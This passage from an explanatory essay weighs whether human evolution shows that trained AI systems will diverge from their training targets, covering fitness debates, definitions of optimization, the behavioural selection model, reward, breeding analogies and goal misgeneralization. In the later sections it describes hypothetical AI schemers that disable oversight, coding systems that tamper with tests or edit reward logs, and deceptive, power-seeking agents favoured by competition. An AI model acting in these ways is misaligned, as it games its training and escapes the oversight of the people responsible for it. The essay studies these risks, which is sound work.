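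In the second, harsher offer, you die now, and something built from your atoms works as hard as possible to spread your genes. This would be about the best offer imaginable to a mind that wanted only genetic fitness, but nearly everyone finds it abhorrent. Fear of death does not fully explain the reaction, at least for Soares, who says he would happily accept if the replacement instead pursued what he would value on full reflection.

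These offers show that genetic fitness is almost nobody's single, overriding goal. But they involve too great a sacrifice to show that people do not want it at all. Many devoted parents would hesitate to be killed and replaced by a machine that looked after their children perfectly, and nobody would conclude that they did not love their children.

Soares asks a third question that better separates the two possibilities. If your children were going to move from biological bodies to silicon ones, would you feel that almost everything of value had been lost? He expects that most parents would go on loving their children, even though the children would no longer have genomes.

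*The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects this distinction. It argues that selection acts on heritable traits, and that DNA is only the material that happens to carry them. If selection favoured copies of the molecule itself, animals would make many spare copies in every cell, which would require very few resources. Most people hope that the future will contain people who resemble them, and on this view that hope is a desire to spread their genes. If that is right, Soares's silicon children might count as reproductive success, provided they resembled their parents and had children who resembled them in turn.

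Nothing in the history of life has tested whether selection favors copies in DNA specifically or copies in any medium, so that history fits both descriptions. The disagreement also doesn't affect the rest of Soares's case, because wanting a few children who take after you is very different from wanting your traits to be as common as possible, in DNA or any other medium.

### Selection in living populations

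When people have fewer children than they could, others can outreproduce them. If differences in family size are partly genetic, selection will favour traits associated with larger families. Goodman and colleagues cite a consistent finding that modern men and women are under selection to have their first child earlier, and a study of American women that found selection for lower cholesterol, lower blood pressure and shorter height.

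Genes have some influence on family size. In 2015 Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated from the DNA of British and Dutch women that common genetic variants account for about 10 per cent of the variation in number of children and 15 per cent in age at first birth. Estimates from twin studies are usually higher. The influence may be quite indirect, for example through health or how long people stay in education.

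An example shows how this could raise birth rates. Suppose equal numbers of couples have 0, 1, 2 and 3 children, for an average of 1.5. Half of all the children come from three-child families and none come from childless couples, so the average child grows up in a family with 2.33 children. If children inherit a fifth of their parents' difference from the average, the next generation will average 0.17 more children per couple, or 1.67, provided nothing else changes.

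In 2019 Jason Collins and Lionel Page added heritable fertility to population projections like those of the United Nations. In their projections, fertility in rich countries tended to recover as people from large families made up a growing share of the population, and the world's population grew larger than in the official forecasts.

So far, other changes have affected fertility much more than selection has. Between 1990 and 2024, little more than one generation, world fertility fell by 1.1 births per woman, more than six times the rise in the example. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied 236 countries and found that the country-specific trend was downward in 219 and levelling off in none. Selection for larger families may be occurring within these populations, but nobody could detect it from the birth rate.

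Ancient DNA shows what selection can do over a longer period. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues released an analysis of DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia during the past 14,000 years and 6,510 living people. They looked for variants whose frequency had moved steadily in one direction, and found 347 places in the genome where selection almost certainly caused the change. Blood type B, for instance, rose from almost zero to about 8 per cent in 6,000 years. A variant that increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from about 2 to 9 per cent and then fell back to 3, another case in which selection changed direction.

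Human evolution therefore did not stop with farming, and there is no reason to think it has stopped since. A commenter on one of the essays in this debate expects selection to correct the mismatch eventually, perhaps by making people love having children more than they enjoy sex. Another replied that culture and technology change so much faster that they may overtake any correction. Yudkowsky's claim requires only that selection could not respond quickly enough, and the birth rates support this.

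### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell gives the most optimistic reading of the human case. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that evolution should be scored by the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape. He compares this with the outcome AI developers fear, in which a system is so badly aligned that humanity dies out and the score is zero. He also argues that if intelligence regularly turned brains against reproduction, we should find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped breeding, but nobody has found any.

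The missing ruins are weak evidence because humans are the only species known to have built cities, and a success rate can't be reliably estimated from one case. Cannell himself points out that people would not be here to discuss the question if their own ancestors had failed.

Cannell's critics mainly objected to the score. They argued that selection favours variants that become more common *relative* to their rivals, whatever happens to the total, as with the tall plants that shade their whole field. One critic accused him of seeing an extreme result of a search and declaring that it had been the goal all along. Another reader countered that measuring relative frequency also has absurd consequences, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten, and was present in all ten, would get a perfect score. Cannell maintained that the exact measure makes no difference to his argument,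 because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

Relative frequency, however, cannot be used to judge humanity as a whole. The shares of all the variants of a gene add up to 100 per cent, so when one family's genes become rarer, another's become more common. Critics can say that a childless couple failed by this measure, but other people's gains offset that loss. Total numbers can be used to judge the species, but they don't show that most people could have had more children. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* wrote that humans produce babies much better than chance but much worse than the optimum, and thought that calling this "aligned" or "misaligned" was a matter of interpretation.

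| Who or what is judged | Period and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The human species | Numbers, up to now | 8.2 billion, far more than any other ape |
| The human species | Births per woman, today | 2.2 and falling, at or near replacement |
| Swedes born 1915–1929 | Descendants, by 2009 | Far fewer than larger families would have given them |
| Genetic variants | Change in frequency, each generation | Some gain exactly what others lose |
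| Individual people | Whether they want children | Most do, usually two or three |
| Individual people | Whether they would give up their lives to spread their genes | Almost nobody would |

The first row may also change. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right about the coming decline, the size of the population in three centuries could be very different from today's. Cannell rejects such forecasts as evidence that alignment fails, because the failure has not happened yet. That is fair up to a point, but the success so far is also recent. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* raises the question of whether human drives serve reproduction only in conditions sufficiently like the ancestral ones. Most of the growth to eight billion came after 1900, when better food and medicine kept children alive and parents had not yet fully adjusted the size of their families.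 That growth does not show that the drives will keep serving reproduction once the adjustment is complete.

In the discussion of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell's written debate with a critic, a reader asked him whether a single superintelligent system would be a success if it cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Cannell conceded that it would not, compared with the futures he expects. His optimism depends on there being many AI systems, each with at least a slight concern for people, so that their other aims conflict and cancel out while the shared concern adds up.

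Humanity reached eight billion people in this way. Some people have no children and others have ten, and the species does well as long as the average is high enough. Someone choosing a single AI system to trust with a great deal of power could not rely on an average, so the last two rows of the table would matter more to them than the first.

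## What the words optimizer, objective and misaligned assume

Cannell and his critics agree on most of the facts about human numbers but disagree about which result to judge evolution by. Asking which result to use assumes that evolution was meant to do something. The words "optimizer", "objective" and "misaligned" imply the same, because engineers mostly use them for things people build on purpose.

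Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of his field, observed that AI researchers would take an everyday word such as "planning", define it precisely for use in a program, and then keep using it in its everyday sense too. In the technical sense, a program plans by searching through sequences of actions. Since we also say that a person making breakfast is planning, it is easy to assume that the person is searching through sequences of actions too. In 1997 Agre called for a "critical technical practice", in which the people who build systems also examine the metaphors in their technical vocabulary.

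Earlier writers had called an unwanted optimizer inside a trained system an "optimization daemon". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace this term, noting that it came from discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. They still called evolution a "base optimizer".

### Two meanings of "optimizer"

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by how it works inside: it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective that it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so. The person who designed it by searching through possible caps was an optimizer. A bottle cap can be described as if it had an objective, but the description is uninformative because the only objective that fits is to behave exactly like a bottle cap.

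Gradient descent meets this definition because the training program contains a formula for the error and uses it to choose the next set of weights. Natural selection does not, because no part of a moth population contains a formula for fitness, and nothing compares possible moths by it. Birds eat the moths they can see, and the survivors breed. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution a base optimizer shortly after giving this definition, which evolution does not meet. This does little harm to their paper, which uses evolution only as an illustration, but it matters more to anyone who treats evolution as evidence about optimizers.

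Yudkowsky's older definition measures optimization by its results. In *Optimization* (2008), he proposed ranking all possible outcomes by some preference ordering and counting how many are at least as good as the one that occurred. If only one outcome in a million is that good, the process exerted about 20 bits of optimization, since 2^20 is about a million. A Toyota Corolla is highly optimized in this sense, although better cars are possible, because almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a car. Yudkowsky told a reader that he wrote "optimization processes" instead of "optimizer" partly so that the term would cover natural selection.

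This calculation needs an ordering, and the result depends on which one the observer picks. Suppose that in a field of 100 plants, tall plants always leave more offspring than short ones but shade the whole field. The field can have from 0 to 100 tall plants, so there are 101 possible states, and selection ends with all 100 tall. If the observer ranks the states by the number of tall plants, this outcome is the best of 101, which is about 6.7 bits of optimization. It is the worst if the observer ranks them by mean fitness, and the score is then zero because every state is at least as good.

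A reader raised the related worry that people could explain almost any behaviour as optimizing some preferences. Yudkowsky answered that calling something an optimizer is justified only when it helps to predict outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008, he argues that if a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to come up heads adds nothing to that description.

Selection on eyes does well by this test, because someone who knows only that an animal's ancestors hunted by sight can predict that its eyes will form a sharp image, without tracing any mutations. Selection does badly when it goes in circles. Yudkowsky himself wrote that if allele A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, nobody can interpret the system as optimizing while it cycles. The yeast that beat its recent ancestors but often lost to the original strain comes close to this.

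In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint instead defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it along the way. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent still converges on 1.414 if someone overwrites its current estimate. Builders similarly put back a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls do not qualify, because they come to rest somewhere else if a player nudges one of them.

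A tree qualifies because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch, although no single part of it does the optimizing. Flint argues that natural selection is not the real optimizer here, since it may explain how the tree came to exist but does not drive its growth. Similarly, when a person chooses dinner, their brain does the choosing, whatever process built it.

Selection often passes Flint's test, but the target may have little to do with high fitness. If a gardener replaces most of the tall plants with short ones, the tall ones take over again, so the field's target state is the one with the lowest mean fitness. The sickle-cell mixture also returns after a disturbance, although it is not the best state for everyone in the population. In peppered moths, the target changes because the favoured colour depends on how polluted the air is.

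| Case | Does it search using an objective it represents? | Does it return to a small set of states after a disturbance? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a simple problem | Yes | Yes, to the lowest error |
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Growing tree | No | Yes, to one of its full-grown forms |
| Selection in the field of plants | No | Yes, to all plants tall |
| Selection on moths while the air changes | No | No, the favoured colour keeps changing |

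So evolution can count as an optimization process for particular traits in steady conditions. The target is then a trait such as tallness or sharp sight, which a biologist has to identify by studying each case. Neither Yudkowsky's definition nor Flint's makes inclusive genetic fitness the target of evolution in general.

Researchers have not settled what these words mean for machines either. *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of its work, lists finding a formal definition of optimization among the group's core problems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

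### Treating organisms as agents and treating nature as one

Biologists also use the language of goals, and philosophers have argued over when this is appropriate. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha distinguishes two ways of doing this. One treats an evolved organism as an agent. In an example Wilson takes from the book, a biologist describes a cactus as if it had the goal of surviving and had adopted spines as its strategy against animals that eat it. The other treats natural selection itself as an agent, a Mother Nature who picks the best traits and discards the rest.

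Okasha defends describing organisms as agents because facts about them can support the description. Many organisms adjust their behaviour to reach an end. Their traits also mostly evolved because they helped the same individual to reproduce, which Okasha calls "unity of purpose". He thinks the description misleads when this unity is missing. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, make the plant male-sterile. These genes can spread because mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through the seed and not the pollen. A biologist who pictures the plant as a single agent trying to reproduce cannot explain the sterility.

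Wilson objects that unity is a matter of degree, since people have many conflicting motives and still count as agents. Okasha's boundary is then less sharp, but it still classifies the cactus correctly. *Biological agency* argues against the much stronger view that neither bodily mechanisms nor selection can explain the agency of organisms, but Okasha's defence does not depend on that view.

Okasha finds no such support for treating nature as an agent. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) reports that he wants biologists to stop doing this because it reinforces the misconception that selection is a directed process leading to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. The models in which mean fitness falls show why that view is wrong. Gardner has used Fisher's theorem to defend talk of agents, arguing that it identifies the individual organism as the agent and the maximization of its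 fitness as the agenda. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit 2021) reports that Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher.

The evolution argument combines the two habits. The claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness describes nature as an agent with a goal, and the claim that humans do not pursue fitness describes humans as agents, which they literally are. Although only the humans want anything, the claims together suggest that two agents want different things.

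Dennett still defends talk of Mother Nature. His "intentional stance" is a method of prediction in which the observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett applies the method to people, animals, computers and evolution. In his view, the method's success in predicting what something does is enough to justify calling it an agent.

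In a passage that Veit quotes, Godfrey-Smith warned in 2009 that this way of thinking is "something of a trap". He said that it helps biologists in some contexts but tends to mislead them about the foundations of their subject and is hard to stop. In an exchange published as *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), Dennett praised the book that contained this warning but complained that he had expected many bad examples and found none. Godfrey-Smith answered that he objected only to picturing evolution as a contest between agents with goals, not to selection, adaptation or optimality.

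Veit describes a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the adults attributed intentions to the shapes. If people take the intentional stance even towards a triangle, then finding it natural to take that stance towards evolution is poor evidence that the stance fits.

von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that half of the description is idle. A person's beliefs help to explain mistakes, as when someone walks to a shop that they wrongly think is open. Mother Nature's beliefs explain nothing, because she simply does whatever she "desires". This matters when people compare selection with AI developers, who can be quite wrong about what their training rewards.

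The evolution argument may be the kind of bad example Dennett asked for. Asking what a squirrel's hoarding is for leads to the correct answer that it stores food for winter. But saying that evolution wanted squirrels to maximize their fitness and got compulsive hoarders instead wrongly makes the same facts sound like a failure.

### What "misaligned" adds

To call something misaligned is to say that it has missed a standard. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, mentions that breeders who select the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop can get aggressive hens that make their neighbours less productive. The breeders planned to get more eggs, and by that standard their plan has gone wrong. If wild birds evolve the same aggression, their neighbours suffer just as much, but no plan has gone wrong because nobody had one.

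Davis's optimist uses a dairy farmer to make the same point Sotala made with his moth breeder. If we say the farmer breeds cows for milk rather than fitness, we should also say that nature selected humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. Humans look aligned under that description, but misaligned under the pessimist's, in which evolution optimized them for only one thing.

Anyone who gives evolution a single target must also decide how much humans count. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* contains a dispute over how much it matters that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. Their existence makes it odd to judge the whole process by one species, although it doesn't change what humans want.

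Yudkowsky and Soares put the word "wanted" in quotation marks when they apply it to natural selection, which makes clear that selection has no desires. But the word still implies a standard for humans to meet, so a reader can conclude that humans turned out wrong.

The word "misaligned" is accurate for AI systems. If a company tries to train an honest chatbot and gets one that flatters users, the result fails the company's own standard, whether or not evolution optimized humans for fitness.

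### The argument without an objective

The evolution argument can do without all three words. In a version that gives evolution no objective, it runs like this:

1. Selection kept some genetic variants because of the effects they had on reproduction in past conditions.
2. Some of these variants gave people motives, such as hunger, that did not represent those effects.
3. In new conditions, people can act on the same motives without producing the same effects.
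4. A training process that keeps changes to a network because of their past effects on a score may likewise produce goals that do not represent the score, and pursuing those goals may stop raising it.

A hungry child wants food without needing any idea of reproduction. Evidence from cats, hummingbirds and newborn babies supports the first two steps for the taste for sugar, and sucralose illustrates the third. None of this requires selection to maximize anything, and it can all be described without the word "fitness". *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, and concludes that biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

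The first step singles out effects on reproduction as causes. If liking sugar had made no difference to how many children people raised, selection would not have spread the liking, and this is true whether or not anybody treats reproduction as a standard. So the step does not reintroduce the objective, though a critic might say it does.

If evolution has no objective, as in the restatement, then selection never trained humans on an exact function, and the human case can no longer support Yudkowsky's claim about heavy training on an exact loss function.

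The fourth step also depends on how closely training resembles selection. Current AI systems, unlike ancestral brains, learn the relevant concepts early. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this makes those concepts more likely to shape the systems' motives.

### Weak and strong forms

The restated argument is close to what Sotala called the weak form, which he accepted in an exchange with a commenter. The weak form is that a system's behaviour may move some unknown distance away from what its training favoured. The strong form is that the human record shows AI systems will, by default, diverge catastrophically from what their training favoured. Sotala argues that the strong form requires evolution to have consistently optimized for a single thing. If it did not, people's present behaviour is no evidence of divergence, because there may never have been a single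 target to diverge from.

The commenter was willing to drop "fitness as the objective" but thought the weak form was enough, even for a sharp left turn. On this view, the argument needs only abstract drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death. Unlike the drive to breathe, which is hardly separate from the act of breathing, these drives leave open almost everything about what to do. People have to work that out by reasoning, and their answer can change suddenly when the facts change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same fears and sympathies as their ancestors learned how diseases work, set up international bodies and eradicated smallpox.

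Sotala replied that those ancestors would have understood. People who had lost relatives to a disease would have cheered a story about magic that destroyed it, and modern readers can follow the motives of the characters in Homer. He suggested that if an AI system's drives carried over to new situations in the same way, people would generally be happy with the result.

The problem with that reply is that developers act on a system's behaviour from outside, as selection does. Ancient and modern people understand each other because they have the same drives, but developers do not share a system's drives merely because they trained it. A system could keep exactly the drives it had in training and still appal its developers by what it does in a new situation.

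The change in behaviour in the smallpox example was drastic but good, so the example doesn't establish danger either. It does show that behaviour can change drastically without any new drive. Whether such a change does harm depends on the system's drives, and we can't determine an AI system's drives from the human record.

The commenter also guessed that AlphaGo has many smaller drives that cover the various situations in a game, rather than one abstract drive to win. Sotala had assumed that its training shaped it towards a single goal. They agreed about what the training rewards, so knowing the reward was not enough to determine what kind of goal AlphaGo has.

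### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris gave a more detailed account of this problem in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). It concerns cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside an AI system that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence by causing behaviour that increases its influence, much as an allele spreads through its effects. Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions that they predict will lead to some result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word only to predict behaviour and do not claim that anything inside the system is structured like a motive. They treat the system as an agent in the same way that biologists treat the cactus as one.

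They trace causes and effects to find out which motivations training favours. Their example is a coding system that is rewarded for passing tests and for high scores from a second model that grades its work. Suppose the system is motivated to raise the number in the log file that records its rewards. As long as passing tests is the best way it has to raise that number, the motivation also raises the reward, and training strengthens it. If the system learns to edit the log file, the number goes up but the reward used in training does not. Sucralose similarly satisfies a sweet tooth without supplying the energy.

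In the simplest version of the model, three kinds of motivation can all do as well as possible. The human counterparts here are only rough:

- **Fitness-seekers** want selection itself or a close cause of it, such as reward. A person who wanted as many descendants as possible would be similar.
- **Schemers** want something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power, and seek reward for its sake. Some parents have children partly to have support in old age.
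- **Kludges** are mixtures of narrower motives that together earn a high reward. Hunger, sexual desire and parental love together led people to reproduce.

A system with the motive its developers intend may receive less reward than a system with any of these motives. If some of the tests are faulty, a system whose only goal is to write correct code will receive less reward than one whose goal is to pass every test.

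Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that motivations that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards. A schemer might disable its oversight given the chance, while a kludge might just keep passing tests. This makes the third step of the restated argument more exact. It also shows that the second step, which describes human ancestors, need not hold for AI, since an AI system can learn what reward is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) examines systems that would pursue reward or something else close to their own selection.

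The conclusion of the original argument is that trained systems will not pursue the target of their training. In the behavioural selection model, some of them might pursue it, which could also be dangerous if the target is flawed.

Besides selection, the model includes what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors, which make some patterns more likely than others before rewards are taken into account. Sources of these priors include habits learned from human text and a bias towards simple goals. Priors play much the same role as the supply of variants in biology. Developers also test systems before release and retrain the ones that misbehave, which has no counterpart in human evolution. They can expose a reward-seeker by offering it a reward for doing harm, but testing can also favour a competent schemer, which has a reason to pass.

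Mallen and Shlegeris accept that the model may fail if early training determines which behaviours a system ever tries. A system punished a few times for one kind of cheating might never discover a subtler kind that would have received more reward. In the follow-up, Mallen adds that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of what AI systems end up wanting. He also thinks that culture explains a huge amount of human motivation that selection in ancestral conditions does not. If so, some motivations that seem to be surprising results of evolution come from culture instead.

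### Which conclusions the restated argument supports

The restated argument fully supports the most modest of the three conclusions, that such a mismatch can happen, because the taste for sugar is enough to show this.

It supports only part of the claim that learned goals are hard to predict. Several motives can produce the same effect, so nobody can deduce the motive from the effect alone. But a forecaster usually has other evidence. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks aliens who watched ancestral humans could have predicted that the humans' civilized descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. AI developers can watch their systems too, although they may not be able to tell from behaviour in training whether they have a schemer or a kludge.

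The restated argument cannot support the prediction of catastrophe. It implies that a motive's effects can change over time, but does not establish how much, how fast or with what harm. The effects of human motives have changed by very different amounts. The taste for sugar now damages many people's health, while the pain of a burn still protects them about as well as it ever did.

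## How far training a neural network resembles natural selection

The fourth step of the restated argument extends it from genes to neural networks. This step relies on the fact that selection and training both keep changes that did well in the past. But training also resembles a child's learning and a farmer's breeding of livestock, and people who prefer those comparisons usually make more hopeful forecasts.

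### Small mutations and gradient descent

Gradient descent calculates how to change every weight, while genetic mutations are random. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that random mutation can nevertheless have nearly the same effect. In their proof, a program adds a small random number to each weight of a single network. It keeps the change if the error does not rise. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. A larger β makes the program less likely to keep a change that raises the error.

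Mutations that lower the error always survive and those that raise it sometimes do not, so the weights drift downhill on average. If the mutations are very small and have variance σ², the average change in a weight per step is

−(βσ²/2) × (slope of the error with respect to that weight).

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise. Suppose there is one weight, the slope is 1, σ is 0.01 and β is 10. Gradient descent moves the weight by 0.0005 per step (the drift), and the noise moves it by about 0.01, so the noise is larger at first. After 400 steps, drift and noise have each moved the weight by about 0.2. After 40,000 steps, drift has moved it by 20 and noise by about 2.

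The proof requires a single network, tiny mutations and an error that depends on the weights in a fixed way. Whitelam and colleagues exclude populations of networks that exchange information, as well as mutations that change a network's layout. Natural populations break these conditions, since organisms mate and shuffle their genes, and a plant's fitness can depend on how tall its neighbours are.

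The result also leaves out how efficiently each method reduces the error. If the program rejects every mutation that raises the error, the formulas imply that a network with a billion weights moves about 0.4σ downhill in an average step and about 22,000σ in random directions. Gradient descent avoids this random movement.

For the evolution argument, the most important limit is that Whitelam and colleagues mutate the network's own weights. Natural selection changes a genome, and a brain then forms through growth and learning. Even if evolution by small mutations resembles gradient descent, the descent is on the genome. The proof therefore rebuts the objection that random mutation has nothing in common with gradient descent, but not the objection that selection never adjusts a brain directly.

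### Learning within a lifetime

That second objection comes from Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who compare evolution in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to training a program that itself trains a network. Someone who knows only what the outer program rewards will struggle to predict the network's behavior. That difficulty is little evidence of how hard the prediction would be for someone who knew the network's own data and training objective.

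Pope estimates that a human brain, at two updates per second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while selection makes one slight adjustment to the gene pool. He also denies that modern people are like a system trained in one environment and released into another. A child born today starts learning from scratch in modern surroundings, so Pope counts her as a new training run on new data.

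Pope is right about what the child learns, but the child also has inborn rewards. She is born liking sugar, for example, and grows up in a world with ice cream. So the evolution argument still applies fairly well to her inborn rewards, though not to most of what she later believes and values.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, draws the same lesson without evolution by imagining a designer named Ev who set out 100,000 years ago to make humans with high inclusive genetic fitness. Ev gave them brains that learn throughout life, and inborn drives to guide the learning, such as pain for injuries and pleasure in sweet food when hungry. She tested these humans on the African savannah, made adjustments and then left them alone. Their descendants avoid walking under ladders, take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

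In this story Ev stands for the programmers, and a person's lifetime of learning stands for the training of an AI system. Byrnes thus accepts the comparison that Pope and Barnett and colleagues recommend, but the designer is still surprised. Ev also has intentions, so her humans can disappoint her. The story redescribes the same facts about people, so it adds no new evidence. It fits best if future systems learn mainly from built-in rewards and then act for a long time without supervision, which Byrnes thinks likely. It fits less well if developers keep testing and retraining them.

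Ev knew the child's drives but not the culture, so she could not have predicted the views on moneylending that Barnett and colleagues expect a child to absorb. AI developers are better placed to make such predictions because they choose both the rewards and most of the data. They lose some of this advantage when a system meets situations nobody anticipated.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that real friendliness and honesty were useful shortcuts for evolution because the genome is small, and that gradient descent doesn't work through a small genome. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that a system can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk, and may likewise learn to imitate friendly people without becoming friendly.

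This is a reason to worry about gradient descent, but it also weakens the case for reasoning from evolution. If people became honest because of a limit that networks don't have, then human evolution is a poor guide to which motives, good or bad, training produces.

### Reward as a measure

Alex Turner raised a different problem in a 2022 essay on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a program strengthens whatever led to reward. He argued that reward is a number the program uses to update the system, and that the system need not represent that number or care about it. Many writers had assumed that a system trained this way would come to want reward.

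The simplest case is a system that chooses between actions A and B. Let p be the probability of A, and let θ be the log-odds of A, which training adjusts. A standard rule changes θ on average by

α × p(1 − p) × (r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards and α sets the step size. Selection between two variants changes the frequency p of variant A by p(1 − p)(w_A − w_B)/w̄, where w_A and w_B are the variants' fitnesses and w̄ is the mean. In both formulas the score measures how strongly the process favours one option over another, which is how Sotala describes fitness.

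Both formulas also give zero when p is zero. Suppose a coding system could earn a high reward by tampering with its own tests. If it tampers in one attempt out of ten, training strengthens the habit quickly. If it tampers in one attempt out of a million, the average effect is about 90,000 times weaker. If it never tampers, training can't reinforce the habit, however high the reward. Turner compares this to a person who knows that heroin would be intensely rewarding and avoids it for that reason.

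Turner's argument shows that reward alone does not determine what an AI system wants. A system that has learned how its training works could still aim for reward deliberately, like the fitness-seekers in Mallen and Shlegeris's model. The argument also implies that a system's indifference to reward need not be a failure. Developers who train a chatbot to be honest want it to care about honesty, and would be alarmed if it cared about its reward instead.

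### Selective breeding

Paul Christiano, who also works on alignment, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection because developers shape training on purpose. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits, at least across the range of behaviour that humans show now. If the smartest friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

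The critic who proposed selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent points to dogs. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Breeders wanted companions, so it would be odd to call dogs a failure for not maximizing their genetic fitness. But the critic admits that superintelligent dogs might not be safe, because they might fill the world with ideal owners and have no further use for real people.

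A member of MIRI's staff answered Christiano with the example of tigers. Their prey confuse orange with green, so selection for camouflage made tigers bright orange to human eyes. AI developers may similarly select for the behaviour they can see while something else changes unnoticed. Breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems. Breeders also start with a familiar animal and change it a little at a time, whereas a network starts with random weights.

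Davis replied that developers can give a network billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which no dog breeder can do, and that networks' bias towards simple functions rules out many strange solutions. The MIRI employee accepted that this bias exists but doubted that anyone knows how to choose the right examples. They were now disagreeing about data and networks, which comparisons with tigers and dogs could not resolve.

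| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning in a lifetime | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | A gene pool | A gene pool | One brain | One network's weights |
| What decides which changes last? | Reproduction, in conditions that shift | The breeder's choices | Inborn rewards and failed predictions | A formula for error or reward |
| Who chooses the surroundings? | Nobody | The breeder | Family, society and the learner | The developers, until release |
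| Where does variety come from? | Mutation and mating | Mutation and mating | Trying things out | Random starting weights, samples of data and varied outputs |
| Can the learner represent the target? | Not in ancestral humans | Hardly | Often | Often, after learning from text |

The formula in the last column is exact, but it differs from what the developers want. *Claude’s Constitution* describes in prose the values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and warns that their behaviour might not always match. A training program cannot compute a slope from prose alone, so developers also need examples, tests and other models that score answers. Developers also decide when to change the formula, which is fixed within a stage but not over the whole of training. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates chosen conversations, and then earns rewards on a changing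 mixture of tasks.

Noise also affects evolution and training differently. Genetic drift can outweigh selection when differences in fitness are very small, but gradient descent can calculate the effect of even a tiny change to a weight. Each training step uses a random sample of examples, which adds noise, though developers can reduce it by using larger samples. If imprecise selection explains some of the gap between human motives and fitness, that part of the explanation does not apply to AI.

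### AI systems as an evolving population

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will themselves evolve as companies and armies copy the successful ones and discard the rest. This claim is easy to confuse with the evolution argument, but the process it describes could happen even if every developer could give a system exactly the goals they chose.

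Hendrycks relies on three conditions that Richard Lewontin, Gould's co-author, set out in 1970: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect how many copies each individual leaves. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agents never to break the law and a rival that tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options and so tend to win business. He expects the systems that survive many rounds of this competition to be deceptive, power-seeking and hard to switch off.

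In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich answer that such a process can satisfy all three conditions without favouring selfishness. Dog breeding satisfies them, yet many breeds are meek because their owners stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Biologists call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By this standard today's AI systems are domesticated, and their traits depend on what people select for. The danger Hendrycks describes would become serious if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without supervision.

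Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed lethal ones on purpose. In Hendrycks's example of two companies, people also keep control of which systems are reproduced, yet the firm with fewer scruples still does better in the market. So the disagreement is largely about whether buyers and regulators will penalize harmful systems as reliably as dog owners penalize biting.

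### When training leaves the goal open

Experiments on trained networks test the fourth step without any comparison to evolution. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization. Agents that had seen the coin in random places in some training levels did this less often.

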